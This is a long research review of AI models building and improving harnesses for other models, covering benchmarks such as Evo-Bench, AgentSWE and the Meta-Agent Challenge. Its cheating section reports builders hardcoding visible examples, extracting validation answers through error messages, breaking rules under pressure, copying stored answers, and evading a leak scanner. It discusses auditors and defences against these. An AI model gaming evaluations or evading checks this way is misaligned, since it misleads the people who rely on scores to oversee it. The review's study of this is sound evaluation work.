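Their harnesses often shared a weakness. The required function returns all its answers together, so a program that exceeds the time limit loses everything unless it has saved its partial answers. This caused several of the scores of zero. It may have caused Sonnet 4.6's zero in science, which pulled the average down to 38.3% even though the other two harnesses scored 56.5% and 58.5%, close to the baseline. A builder that starts from a seed harness, as in the Evo-Bench test by Huang and colleagues, at least has a working program to fall back on.

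The published results only cover models up to Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, and newer models can probably do better. The average rose from 26.2% to 39.3% on terminal tasks and from 44.3% to 60.9% on software repair between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

### A newer test with a broader request

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on a later model. In ten of its tasks, a builder starts from an empty workspace and must deliver a complete agent that fits a written request. One request is for a tool that translates scientific PDFs while preserving equations and layout, and produces an offline viewer that links each paragraph to its translation. The builder gets two example cases and up to eight hours and ten submissions. Six hidden cases then test the finished agent, including on parts of the request that the examples leave out.

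The target in the main runs is GPT-5.6 Sol, which is also one of the builders, so these runs don't test whether strong models can help weaker ones. They do show that a capable target has not so far made building from scratch easy. On a scale of 0 to 100, the best builder, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 19.1, and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.7. Twenty of the 50 runs scored zero, and only three scored above 50, all on theorem proving or software repair.

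These scores aren't directly comparable with those of the Meta-Agent Challenge, because the requests are much broader and a model grades the results against a detailed rubric. There is also no human-built agent for reference, so a score of 19 could be poor or could be respectable for a very hard task. In 58% of the recorded hidden test executions, the agent failed a basic validity check, usually because it exited with an error or ran out of time. Reading the code did not reliably reveal such failures. A model that graded the programs without running them gave an average of 44.2 points to those that scored zero when run and 45.8 to the others, excluding the weakest builder's programs.

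Scores on the visible cases were also misleading. Eleven runs finished development with at least 90 points, then averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. Some drop was likely because two examples can't cover a long list of requirements, but providing more than two did not clearly help. In a separate experiment on two of the tasks, providing two examples instead of none raised the average by about 30 points. Increasing the number from two to four did not change the score on PDF translation and lowered the score on making presentations from 33.5 to 15.2. That last drop could be partly luck, since each condition had only three runs.

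Wang and colleagues then tried giving the builders advice. Prescribing a design made no difference to PDF translation and cut the presentation score from 29.6 to 7.4. Telling the builders to invent more test cases and run their agents on them worked slightly better. The PDF score rose from 39.2 to 48.9, which is within the variation between runs, and the presentation scores became more consistent.

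Repeated builds varied here too, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash producing three software-repair agents that scored 0, 33.3 and 56.8. The builder's own harness may also matter, since GPT-5.5 scored 21.8 on PDF translation when it worked in Codex and 42.8 when it worked in OpenCode, though each of those two scores comes from a single build. In the Meta-Agent Challenge, the OpenAI and Google models worked in different tools from the rest, so the rankings may partly reflect the tools as well as the models.

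### Cheating by builders

Qwen3.6 produced an extreme case of fitting the visible examples. Asked for an agent that analyses databases, it wrote a 2,073-line program that never calls a language model. The program recognises phrases from the two example requests and runs queries written for them. Its development score reached 99, but it failed all six hidden cases.

Whether this counts as cheating or bad engineering depends partly on definitions. The Meta-Agent Challenge's instructions explicitly forbid the builder from writing practice answers into its program, using any model other than the assigned one, or downloading the test problems. After each run, an auditing agent reads the builder's records and code and labels the run clean, suspicious or cheating.

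The auditor flagged five runs, most of them by GPT-5.3-Codex. None gained a higher test score by cheating. Three were GPT-5.3-Codex's worst runs in their respective domains, scoring 1.7%, 6.0% and 13.5%. Lu and colleagues left the flagged runs in the averages, which lowers that model's scores and makes its results look more erratic. Without the flagged run, its average on software repair would be 41.0% instead of 29.3%, and the two remaining scores are almost identical.

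In the most elaborate case, GPT-5.3-Codex used the evaluation service's error messages to extract all 591 science questions in the validation set, along with their answers. These answers leaked from the container that was supposed to protect them, but they were useless on the test, which has different questions. Lu and colleagues' claim that their defences neutralised every exploit therefore holds for the test scores but not for the validation answers. A service that returned only a general failure notice would be safer, though it would also make legitimate debugging harder.

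Lu and colleagues also tested builders under more pressure, in eight trials where the target's access key didn't work and the builder couldn't properly test its program. The builder clearly broke the rules in seven trials and produced a valid program in the eighth. Earlier, the researchers had directly told models to find and exploit weaknesses in the evaluation, and the models refused almost every time. Refusing to cheat on request is poor evidence of how a model will behave when it can't complete its task honestly. The seven violations are also weak evidence of how builders behave in ordinary use, because the trials were designed to provoke them. The auditor flagged about 4% of ordinary runs.

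That 4% is only as reliable as the auditor. The auditor agreed with a human reviewer on all eight trials without a key, which Lu and colleagues take as evidence that its labels are reliable. But eight cases are very few. An auditor that is right 70% of the time would get all eight right about 6% of the time, and one that called every run a violation would have agreed on seven. The trials therefore give almost no information about false alarms and none about subtler cheating in ordinary runs. The auditor also runs on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the builders it judges.

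### Which defences hold up?

Written prohibitions against cheating seem weak. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and measured how often agents' final submissions relied on them. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest rate, 20.8%, and Claude Opus 4.6 the highest, 76.1%. Prompts that stressed the validity of the result did not reliably reduce the cheating. The shortcuts were deliberately tempting, so these rates don't measure how often agents cheat in general.

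Separation works better if it covers everything the score depends on. The Meta-Agent Challenge keeps the answers in another container, routes all calls to the target through a gateway, scans the builder's code for forbidden connections and withholds the key to the test set. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes what can happen without such a barrier. In early runs, agents found the expected answers in a folder of stored results from previous evaluations and copied them. The researchers noticed because some agents passed a test case that was impossible to pass without cheating. That case was included by accident, but including one on purpose would be an easy way to detect leaks.

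The files that calculate the score also need protection, which has to come from outside the harness that the builder is allowed to change. As *Harmony Harness* (2026) points out, a harness with permission to edit those files could change its own score, and the code of Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness does not prevent this.

A builder can also get a misleading score without tampering with the grader. In one *Harmony Harness* search for harnesses that write secure code, a candidate got a perfect score on all 30 search tasks, compared with 46.7 for the original harness, but the researchers read the code it produced and found that it was not secure. Scores from model judges can mislead in a similar way. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, one revision raised an agent's score by matching the judge's preferred wording, while the agent's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. The Meta-Agent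 Challenge avoids the problem of judges rewarding wording by scoring with known answers and software tests, but AgentSWE depends on a model judge for the agents that builders write from scratch.

Held-out tasks and retests of apparent successes catch much of what remains. *DarwinX* (2026) keeps a revised harness only if its gains survive a second check. An audit of 370 successful runs with its final harness found no cheating in the harness itself. The audit flagged two runs and confirmed one shortcut, in which the target had read an answer in the task's public documentation. The target solved that task legitimately with the same harness in three of its other four attempts.

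## Can a capable model improve a harness that must serve many kinds of task?

In the Meta-Agent Challenge, builders wrote a separate harness for each kind of task, so a rule that helped with mathematics could not interfere with software repair. A general assistant uses one harness for all its work, so a change made for one kind of task can hurt performance on another.

Evo-Bench (Huang et al., August 2026) tests whether the builder can improve a single harness that must serve web research, office work and general assistant tasks.

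### How Evo-Bench works

The target is DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller model in DeepSeek's V4 family. Beyond a command line and a way to submit an answer, the seed harness has no tools, and it doesn't plan or check anything. The tasks come from five public benchmarks:

| Domain | Source benchmarks | Validation tasks | Held-out tasks | Weight in overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | BrowseComp, Humanity's Last Exam | 64 | 256 | 40% |
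| Office | GDPval, APEX-Agents | 64 | 128 | 40% |
| General | Claw-Eval | 32 | 64 | 20% |

In BrowseComp, the target must find facts that are hard to find on the web. In GDPval, it must produce finished work, such as spreadsheets and slides. APEX-Agents consists of professional tasks that involve a collection of files. Claw-Eval tests an assistant that acts through tools, and a task counts as passed only if the target succeeds in all three attempts.

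The builder has up to 20 rounds, 1,000 steps and 48 hours. In each round it can read complete records of the target's validation runs, the expected answers and the grader's comments, and can edit any part of the target's harness. All nine builders work in the same harness, modelled on Claude Code, so the ranking doesn't depend on which company's coding tool each builder uses.

Showing the builder the answers helps it diagnose failures but also makes cheating easier. The target therefore runs in a separate sandbox without the answers, and a scanner checks what it retrieves from the web for leaked benchmark answers. An audit of every run found attempts to evade the scanner only in MiniMax-M3's case. Huang and colleagues set the affected scores to zero and report the corrected result.

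### Choosing tasks that respond to the harness

A task that the target passes in every harness, or fails in every harness, can't show whether a builder has improved anything. To find more useful tasks, Huang and colleagues first had four models evolve harnesses on 320 unrelated tasks, and kept 12 varied harnesses, three from each model. They then ran 2,329 candidate tasks in all 12 and calculated the harness sensitivity of each task *x*:

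Sens(*x*) = corr(*m*ₕ(*x*), *Q*ₕ), taken across the 12 harnesses *h*

Here *m*ₕ(*x*) is harness *h*'s score on task *x*, and *Q*ₕ is its average score on all the other tasks. "Corr" is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It is high when the harnesses that do well on the other tasks also do well on *x*.

Suppose there are only four harnesses and two tasks:

| | Harness A | Harness B | Harness C | Harness D | Sensitivity |
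|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average on other tasks | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | |
| Task 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Task 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.45 |

The harness averages differ from their mean of 45 by −15, −5, 5 and 15. The scores on task 1 differ from their mean by −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Multiplying each harness's two differences and adding the products gives 20. The squared differences add up to 500 for the averages and 1 for the task, so the correlation is 20 ÷ √(500 × 1), or 0.89. For task 2 the products add up to −10, which gives a correlation of −0.45. Both tasks have the same average score and the same spread, so choosing tasks by spread alone would treat them as equally useful, even though better harnesses tend to score higher only on task 1.

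Huang and colleagues dropped the 397 tasks with a sensitivity of zero or less and grouped the rest by difficulty. They took the most sensitive tasks from each group and split them at random between the validation and held-out sets. Some groups in Claw-Eval had too few tasks left, so the researchers added eight whose sensitivity was slightly negative.

Selecting tasks this way makes the test better at distinguishing between builders, but it also makes the gains larger than they would be on ordinary work, because it removes most of the tasks on which the harness makes little difference. It also affected the benchmarks unevenly. Only 6% of BrowseComp candidates and 8% of those from Humanity's Last Exam had a sensitivity of zero or less, compared with 32% for APEX-Agents, 38% for Claw-Eval and 44% for GDPval. A task unrelated to harness quality would have a negative sensitivity about half the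 time, so the GDPval figure is close to chance. One reason for the unevenness may be that two-thirds of the candidates were search tasks. If *Q*ₕ counts all candidates equally, it mostly measures how good a harness is at search.

With only 12 harnesses, sensitivity is also a rough estimate. A task whose true correlation is zero would typically score about 0.3 or −0.3 by chance.

A further concern is that the 12 harnesses were written by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first three of these models are also the top three in the final ranking, which doesn't include Sonnet 5. They may be the best builders, but the test consists of tasks on which their own earlier harnesses made a difference, which could have given them an advantage.

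### Most of the gap to human engineers

The human-built reference is a combination of three harnesses: MiroFlow for search, Stirrup for office work and Claw-Eval's own for general tasks.

| Builder | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 36.3 | 37.8 | 59.4 | 41.5 |
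| MiniMax-M3 | 33.6 | 41.7 | 56.3 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 34.8 | 38.8 | 50.0 | 39.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.4 | 39.1 | 48.4 | 39.1 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 34.5 | 38.1 | 48.4 | 38.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 24.2 | 40.4 | 50.0 | 35.9 |
| *Seed harness* | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| *Human-built harnesses* | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, the best builder, raised the target's score by 16.6 points, about 93% of the 17.8-point gain from the human-built harnesses. Opus 4.8 achieved about 90% of that gain. Most builders did much worse when they built from scratch. A single harness also came close to matching three specialised ones.

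The order of the top scores means little. In one run, the builder tested the same code three times on the validation set, and the scores differed by up to 2.2 points. Scores on the held-out set should vary less because it is larger, but each builder had only one run, so neither the half-point difference between Sol and Opus nor the 1.2-point difference between Sol and the human-built harnesses is reliable. The weakest builder's 12.5-point search gain is far too large to be noise.

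The overall score also doesn't show how uneven the gains were across kinds of task. Search accounts for 13.1 of the 16.6 points Sol gained. With search excluded and the other weights kept in the same proportions, Sol gained 5.8 points, the human-built harnesses 6.3, Opus 3.5 and GLM-5.2 half a point.

Scores on office work barely changed. The largest gain was 3.3 points, from MiniMax-M3, and two builders finished slightly below the seed. The grading also matters more here than in search. Another model, Qwen3.7-Plus, grades both, but it compares search answers with a short reference answer, which leaves little room for judgment. For the office work in GDPval, it scores whole documents against a list of criteria, and the builder can read its comments during validation. A three-point gain could come from better work or from work that suits this judge.

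Huang and colleagues call the results of Sol and Qwen3.7-Max on general tasks a milestone because both beat the human-built harness. The lead is two tasks out of 64 (38 against 36), and even the 11-point gain over the seed is only seven tasks.

### How much of the search gain is just web access?

The seed harness has no search tool, and half of the search tasks require finding facts on the web. The target model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, is clearly able to search. Its developer's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives it a score of 73.2% on the full BrowseComp at maximum effort. That score isn't comparable with Evo-Bench's search scores, which include Humanity's Last Exam and use harder BrowseComp questions, but it suggests that the seed's 11.7% is due more to missing tools than to the model's ability.

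Huang and colleagues don't report a run of the seed with only a search tool added, which would show how much of the gain came from the tool alone, but the spread of results allows a rough estimate. Five of the nine builders gained between 21.9 and 24.6 points on search, and three gained between 32.8 and 34.8. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is in the lower group. By its third round it had added web search, page fetching, file and Python tools, some filters and written guidance. Its validation score never rose above its third-round level, and it spent most of the remaining rounds adjusting prompts and filters. So a fairly basic set of tools was probably enough for about 23 points, or two-thirds of the 35 that the human-built harness gained. The best builders' additional 10 points or so would then have come from more careful engineering.

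Writing a working search tool unprompted is still an achievement for a builder, but any engineer would have tried that first.

A missing basic feature can lower scores just as much when the target already has access to the text. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026), models revised a 49-line seed harness on tasks from five benchmarks at once. The builder and the target were the same model, so the study doesn't test whether a model can help a weaker one, but it does test one harness on many kinds of task. One benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, lets the target search a fixed collection of documents from the command line. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the seed harness scored 34% on it and the revised harness scored 90%. A broad search could print tens of millions of characters. The seed harness passed all of them to the model, which exceeded the model's input limit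 and ended the run on 65 tasks. The revised harness cut long outputs short, and the target then answered 57 of those 65 tasks correctly.

On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 88.5% with a method from *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) that evolves only the harness's rules for what the model keeps in its context. That score is within 0.6 points of OpenClaw, an established harness.

Xu found smaller gains where the seed was not missing something so basic. On held-out tasks from the five benchmarks used for revision, GPT-5.6 Sol gained an average of 5.0 points over three separate builds (95% interval 1.5 to 8.6), close to its 5.8-point gain in Evo-Bench outside search. This brought its average to 60.6%, which matched the 59.6% it averaged with Codex, OpenAI's own harness. On such tasks, a careful human-built harness may not help a strong target model much more than that.

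### An earlier test, one benchmark at a time

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), the Scale Labs study, had already tested builders that revise a seed harness. The gains came on tool use, with hardly any on reasoning. The main target model was GPT-4.1 mini, and the builders ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex. The system around the builder, also called VeRO, saves every version of the target's harness, shows the builder detailed records of each run, hides the test questions and allows only eight evaluations. Unlike in Evo-Bench, the builder produces a separate harness for each of five benchmarks.

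The best set-up, with Sonnet 4.5 as the builder, averaged 61% across the five benchmarks, compared with 50% for the seed harnesses. On GAIA, a set of multi-step questions, the seed had no tools, and the average rose from 7% to 26%. On TAU-Bench Retail, where the target handles customer requests for a shop, the seed already had its full set of tools, and the average still rose from 38% to 55%. The retail result is therefore better evidence that a builder can do more than supply missing tools.

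Ursekar and colleagues also tested budgets of 2 to 32 evaluations on the reasoning questions and got about the same result with each.

The builder seems to do better when it can edit more of the harness. When Sonnet 4.5 could edit only prompts, tool descriptions and settings, the average fell to 54%. GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method, had access to the same parts and also reached 54%. The seven-point advantage of wider access is only suggestive, because there were just three runs per benchmark.

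Results with other target models were mixed. The best retail harness, built for GPT-4.1 mini, added 24 points to GPT-4.1's score and 22 to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. The best GAIA harness from the same builder raised a small Qwen model's score by 8 points but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 6. In *Agents Can Now Improve Other Agents*, a summary for Scale AI, Siegel (2026) reports that new tools and workflows transferred to other target models, while rewritten prompts transferred unevenly and sometimes did worse than the seed.

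VeRO has no human-built harnesses for comparison, so it can't show how close the builders came to matching an engineer. One of its tests has a better starting point, a public terminal harness running Claude Haiku 4.5. The best of three builds raised the Terminal-Bench tasks passed from 27 to 33 out of 89, but the builder had practised on those same tasks. Another build cut the runs that crashed or timed out from 41 to 27, but passed only as many tasks as before. Some of the tasks that no longer crashed ended in a wrong answer, and the changes broke others that had passed.

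### What GPT-5.6 Sol built

In Evo-Bench, Sol handled different kinds of task separately. Its harness begins with a router, code that sorts each task by kind and selects the prompts and tools for it. For search tasks, Sol wrote tools that search the web and fetch pages, and a cleaner that strips scripts and styling from a page but keeps the links.

It split office work into two kinds. For tasks like those in APEX-Agents, the harness keeps track of the file, page or spreadsheet cell behind each piece of evidence and has important values recalculated. For tasks like those in GDPval, the target has to produce the file, reopen it and inspect how it looks. For general tasks, the harness recovers from empty or premature replies, removes passwords from the output and blocks emails from being sent when the user only wanted them drafted.

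Huang and colleagues criticize this design because Sol routed around conflicts between domains instead of finding mechanisms that would help everywhere. The shared parts stayed primitive. The planner does little, the message history only grows, and the final check lets almost everything through.

Routing is a sensible way to write software for known kinds of work, and the human-built reference also uses a different harness for each domain. But it makes the result weaker evidence of a general harness. The held-out tasks come from the same five benchmarks as the validation tasks, so a router that recognises only those five will score as well on the final test as one that could handle new kinds of task.

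Held-out tasks can share even narrower quirks with the practice tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* gives an example from LiveMath, a set of multiple-choice questions on research mathematics. In 21 of 35 practice questions, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proved, and that option was right every time. Three harness-building methods found this pattern. Using a harness built by one of them, a very small model correctly answered all 53 test questions that had such an option, and 22 of the other 71. The audit in Evo-Bench looked for leaked answers, and Huang and colleagues do not describe searching the finished harnesses for patterns of this kind.

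Xu tested for this more directly by running Sol's revised harness on five benchmarks that were not used to develop it. It beat the seed by 12.5 points on average, but almost all of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus. On the other four, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an interval that includes zero. The revised harness did not measurably hurt performance on unfamiliar kinds of task, and it helped mainly where the seed had been failing.

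### Early peaks and late mistakes

To measure a builder's progress along the way, Huang and colleagues use the Anytime Validation Score, which is the best validation score so far, averaged over all rounds:

AnytimeVal = (*S*₁\* + *S*₂\* + … + *S*₂₀\*) ÷ 20

Here *S*ₜ\* is the highest validation score that the builder has reached by round *t*. If the builder stops early, its best score so far counts for each remaining round. Suppose one builder scores 35, 45, 40, 50 and 42 over five rounds. Its best scores so far are 35, 45, 45, 50 and 50, which average 45. Another builder scores 35, 35, 36, 40 and 50, which average 39.2. Both reached 50, but the first had a good harness sooner. The first builder's drop to 42 in the last round doesn't affect the measure, even if that is the version submitted.

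Opus 4.8 had the highest Anytime Validation Score, 51.4, followed by GLM-5.2 with 51.0 and Sol with 50.1. Since Sol scored highest on the held-out tasks, Huang and colleagues conclude that the other two found good designs quickly and then often made them worse. The differences are small for single runs, but the pattern is easier to see in three weaker builders that Huang and colleagues traced round by round.

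DeepSeek-V4-Pro peaked at 46.5 in round 3. It dismissed that score as an outlier without retesting the version, and after 15 rounds it submitted a version that scored 42.6. Qwen3.6-27B reached 49.7 in round 10. Five rounds later it added a faulty check that crashed 159 of the 160 validation tasks, and its repairs only brought the score back to 45.4. It attributed most of the difference to noise and submitted the later version. That was probably a mistake, because it had tested the earlier code three times and all three scores were at least two points higher.

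Kimi K2.7 Code was more careful. Its validation score peaked at 45.9 in round 13, and after trying seven more ideas that didn't help, it restored that version. Even so, it finished below the other two on the held-out tasks. Its harness gained about 13 points over the seed's validation score of about 33, but only 9.0 on the held-out tasks. DeepSeek's submission gained about the same on both, 9.6 and 9.4. We would expect this difference if Kimi's best version scored well on validation partly by luck. Restoring the version with the best validation score is still sensible, but it recovers less performance than that score indicates.

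In a separate comparison, Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 both scored higher with 15 rounds than with 10, and higher still with 20. But many builders didn't use all the rounds and steps they were allowed. Qwen3.7-Max stopped after 15 rounds and about 200 of its 1,000 steps, while Sol used all 20 rounds.

Sol's persistence pushed its cost as a builder above $500, whereas GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each cost under $40 and finished 2.8 and 4.8 points behind it, respectively. Even the cheapest builder, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gained 9.4 points. These costs cover the builder's own computation, but not running the target on the validation set up to 20 times or grading the results. Several runs with cheaper builders might well be a better use of a company's money than one run with Sol, although nobody has tested that on Evo-Bench.

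The ranking stops at models from the summer of 2026, so it probably understates what builders can do now.

### When one domain pays for another

Huang and colleagues repeated the building process for two other target models, with Qwen3.7-Max and GLM-5.2 as the builders. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a weaker target, the overall score roughly doubled, from 13.9 to 27.9 with one builder and 29.2 with the other. Its office score rose from 14.2 to 33.0 and 34.0. A harness can therefore greatly improve performance on office tasks. The gains on these tasks in the main test may have been tiny only because DeepSeek-V4-Flash already did them about as well as it could with a bare command line.

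With the stronger GLM-5.2 as the target, the two builders parted ways:

| Harness for GLM-5.2 | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 18.0 | 40.2 | 73.4 | 38.0 |
| Built by Qwen3.7-Max | 38.3 | 45.1 | 46.9 | 42.7 |
| Built by GLM-5.2 | 35.6 | 45.2 | 80.3 | 48.4 |

Huang and colleagues count both as improvements and call harness evolution highly robust to a change of target. The overall score supports this, but the harness from Qwen3.7-Max lowered the general score from 73.4 to 46.9. That is 17 fewer tasks out of 64, too large a drop to attribute to chance in a single evaluation. Qwen3.7-Max had tied for the best general score when the target was DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

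The weights in the overall score masked the loss on general tasks, which subtracted only 5.3 points while search added 8.1 and office work 2.0. A builder that aims for the highest overall score has no reason to reject this tradeoff, but someone who uses the assistant for everyday errands would notice the loss at once. The evaluation service reports results by domain, so it would be easy to add a rule against lowering the score in any of them.

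Huang and colleagues don't explain the fall, but other studies show how a change can help one kind of task and harm another. In one of Ursekar and colleagues' experiments, a builder added a tool that verifies answers in several steps. The tool raised accuracy on GAIA's complicated questions by 5.7 points but lowered accuracy on simple factual questions by 17.8 points, because the extra steps interfered with answering them.

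Xu traced two more cases in harnesses by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the first, Sol's harness deleted old messages to keep long tasks within the model's input limit. In a simulated bank, the deleted messages included the customer's requests, and that run scored below the seed. Later, Sol spent two rounds adapting the harness to a new set of tasks, with 20 solved tasks from the earlier benchmarks mixed into each round as a safeguard. In one round, it added a rule that made one category of tasks in an earlier benchmark impossible to complete. None of the old tasks in that round belonged to the category, so Sol had no failure to learn from, and the score on that benchmark dropped from 47 to 38.

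## What do builders put in a harness, and which parts do the work?

Xu traced one bad score to one bad rule, which explains only a single harness. To find out which parts usually help, researchers need to compare many harnesses written for the same job. *AI4AI at Test-Time*, published in August 2026 by Qian and colleagues at Salesforce and the University of Illinois, provides 72 of them. These harnesses were written for questions about the minds of story characters, a test of theory of mind. That is not an agentic task, but the study is relevant here because the researchers read the code of every harness and recorded what it contained.

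*Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues, 2023) gives a typical story. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. The question is what Noor believes is in the pitcher. The correct answer is almond milk if she sees the swap and oat milk if she doesn't. A model that only tracks what is really in the pitcher gets the second case wrong.

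### The builds and their scores

Eight models built harnesses. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, worked at four levels of reasoning effort, making 11 configurations in total. Each configuration built three harnesses in each coding tool it used. Together they wrote 57 harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini and 15 for a stronger model, Gemini-3.5-flash. A builder could write any program, and had 195 questions with answers (5% of the data) to practise on.

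The final test had 3,900 questions from four sets. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026) gives the same total for the four complete sets, so the test apparently includes the practice questions. The overlap makes little difference, because the harnesses did only slightly better on the practice questions.

*UserHarness* also describes the human-built harness in the comparison. The overall score is the plain average of the four sets:

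| Question set | What it asks about | Choices | GPT-5.4-mini alone | In GPT-5.5's harnesses | In the human-built harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | Beliefs and actions after a change the character may have missed | 2 | 50.3 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Hi-ToM | What one person thinks another person thinks | Several | 56.9 | 80.3 | 86.6 |
| MMToM-QA | The goal behind someone's search of a house | 2 | 41.2 | 84.2 | 98.2 |
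| MuMA-ToM | Whether one person is helping or hindering another | 3 | 46.9 | 85.7 | 95.7 |
| Average | | | 48.8 | 87.5 | 93.9 |

All 57 harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini beat the plain prompt. They averaged 76.3%, and the best, built by GPT-5.5, reached 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 61.9% with a plain prompt. In the human-built harness, however, GPT-5.4 averaged 94.6% on the same four sets, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4-mini.

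The starting score of 48.8% also looks too low. The model did no better than guessing on BigToM and worse than guessing on MMToM-QA. Qian, Liu and Ji used a different plain prompt that let the model reason before answering, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 76.4% on BigToM and averaged 53.7% over the four sets. From that baseline, the average uplift would be about 23 points instead of 27.5, which is still large.

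### Twelve techniques

Qian and colleagues sorted the contents of the harnesses into twelve techniques. The last three columns below compare the average scores of harnesses with and without each technique.

| Technique | What the harness does | Used in (of 57) | Average with | Average without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format enforcement | Makes sure each reply yields a valid answer | 57 | 76.3 | – | – |
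| Greedy decoding | Removes randomness from the target's replies | 56 | 76.2 | 87.1 | −11.0 |
| Routing | Picks a method by type of question | 54 | 76.5 | 73.2 | +3.3 |
| Forced reasoning | Requires written steps before the answer | 45 | 76.5 | 75.8 | +0.7 |
| Polarity logic | Handles negated questions separately | 45 | 78.2 | 69.3 | +9.0 |
| Token-budget tuning | Adjusts the permitted length of replies | 43 | 75.2 | 79.9 | −4.7 |
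| Hybrid fallback | Turns to the target when no rule applies | 34 | 77.9 | 74.0 | +4.0 |
| Deterministic solver | Works out the answer in code | 31 | 77.5 | 75.0 | +2.6 |
| Structured extraction | Puts the facts of the story into a fixed form | 29 | 79.0 | 73.6 | +5.5 |
| Solved examples | Includes worked questions in the prompt | 12 | 79.6 | 75.5 | +4.2 |
| Verification | Has a further model call review the answer | 7 | 67.9 | 77.5 | −9.7 |
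| Voting | Takes the most common of several answers | 3 | 79.9 | 76.1 | +3.8 |

Format enforcement prevents the target from losing points for a correct answer in the wrong form. If the grader accepts only a letter and GPT-5.4-mini replies that Noor saw the swap and so expects almond milk, the harness can match the reply to option B or ask again for a letter. Such failures can ruin a score. In *UserHarness*, where an unreadable answer counts as wrong, the small model Qwen3-8B scored 50.9% on Hi-ToM with the plain prompt and exactly 0% with a prompt that told it to check every option for contradictions. Guessing would have got some of the 1,200 questions right, so the model was almost certainly not answering in the required form.

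In Evo-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a router that chooses the target model's prompt by type of question. If a story has people walking in and out of rooms, the harness might use a Hi-ToM prompt with an instruction to list who was present at each step. A question about helping and hindering would get a different prompt.

Polarity logic handles words such as "least" that reverse what a question asks for. *MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives an example. John asks where the beer is, and Mary sends him to the coffee table. If Mary was trying to hinder John, where is she *least* likely to believe the beer was? The answer is the coffee table, because she would not have sent him where she expected him to find it. A model that overlooks "least" picks one of the other options. A harness can detect that word and either warn the target or ask it for the most likely option and work backwards.

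With forced reasoning, the harness makes the target write down what Noor saw, and then what she therefore believes, before choosing an option. A deterministic solver can answer without the target. The code looks for the sentence about whether Noor sees the swap, then picks the option with the new contents if she does and the one with the old contents if she doesn't.

How often a technique appears partly reflects the builders' instructions, which told them to reduce the target's "cognitive load" and suggested methods including routing, format enforcement and processing in code. But the instructions also suggested solved examples and verification, which few builders used.

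### Which techniques go with higher scores?

Polarity logic has the largest positive difference, followed by structured extraction. Both address a specific kind of error the target makes on these questions. The figures for greedy decoding, routing and voting mean little because, for each, one of the two groups has three or fewer harnesses.

Even the better-supported differences are hard to interpret. The average score of a builder's harnesses ranged from 56.3% for Grok-0.1 to 87.5% for GPT-5.5, and Qian and colleagues did not adjust for this, so a technique that strong builders favour will look effective even if it has no effect. They describe the differences as associations because a harness usually combines several techniques.

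Forced reasoning made almost no difference, perhaps because the target often reasons in writing anyway. When Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open-weight models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time (*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*). With step-by-step prompting, the most accurate of the study's 36 models gained 2.7 points compared with asking it to answer directly, and 16.0 points compared with forcing it to answer immediately. On Hi-ToM itself, He, Wu and colleagues (2023) found in *HI-TOM* that step-by-step prompting raised GPT-4's accuracy by only 1.8 points.

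The low scores of harnesses with verification come from just seven cases, but an experiment in *UserHarness* is consistent with them. The human-built harness uses rules to derive an answer, then has the model review it. When Qian, Liu and Ji let the model overrule the rules, accuracy fell for every model they tried, because the models rejected many correct answers. Unlike running a script, as in the server log example, this kind of review gives the model another opinion rather than an error message.

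An experiment that adds one part at a time is better evidence than a comparison of finished harnesses. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) ran one on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, adding individual parts of an evolved harness to the seed harness it started from. The full evolved harness beat the seed by 7.3 points. Memory, tools and middleware (code that runs between the model's actions) each helped when added alone, and their gains sum to 11.1 points. The evolved system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3 points, but that is about two of the benchmark's 89 tasks, so the prompt may not really be harmful. The more useful finding is that good parts can interfere with each other. Several parts pushed the target to check its work before finishing, so with all of them in place it spent turns on repeated checks.

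### More thought, not more testing

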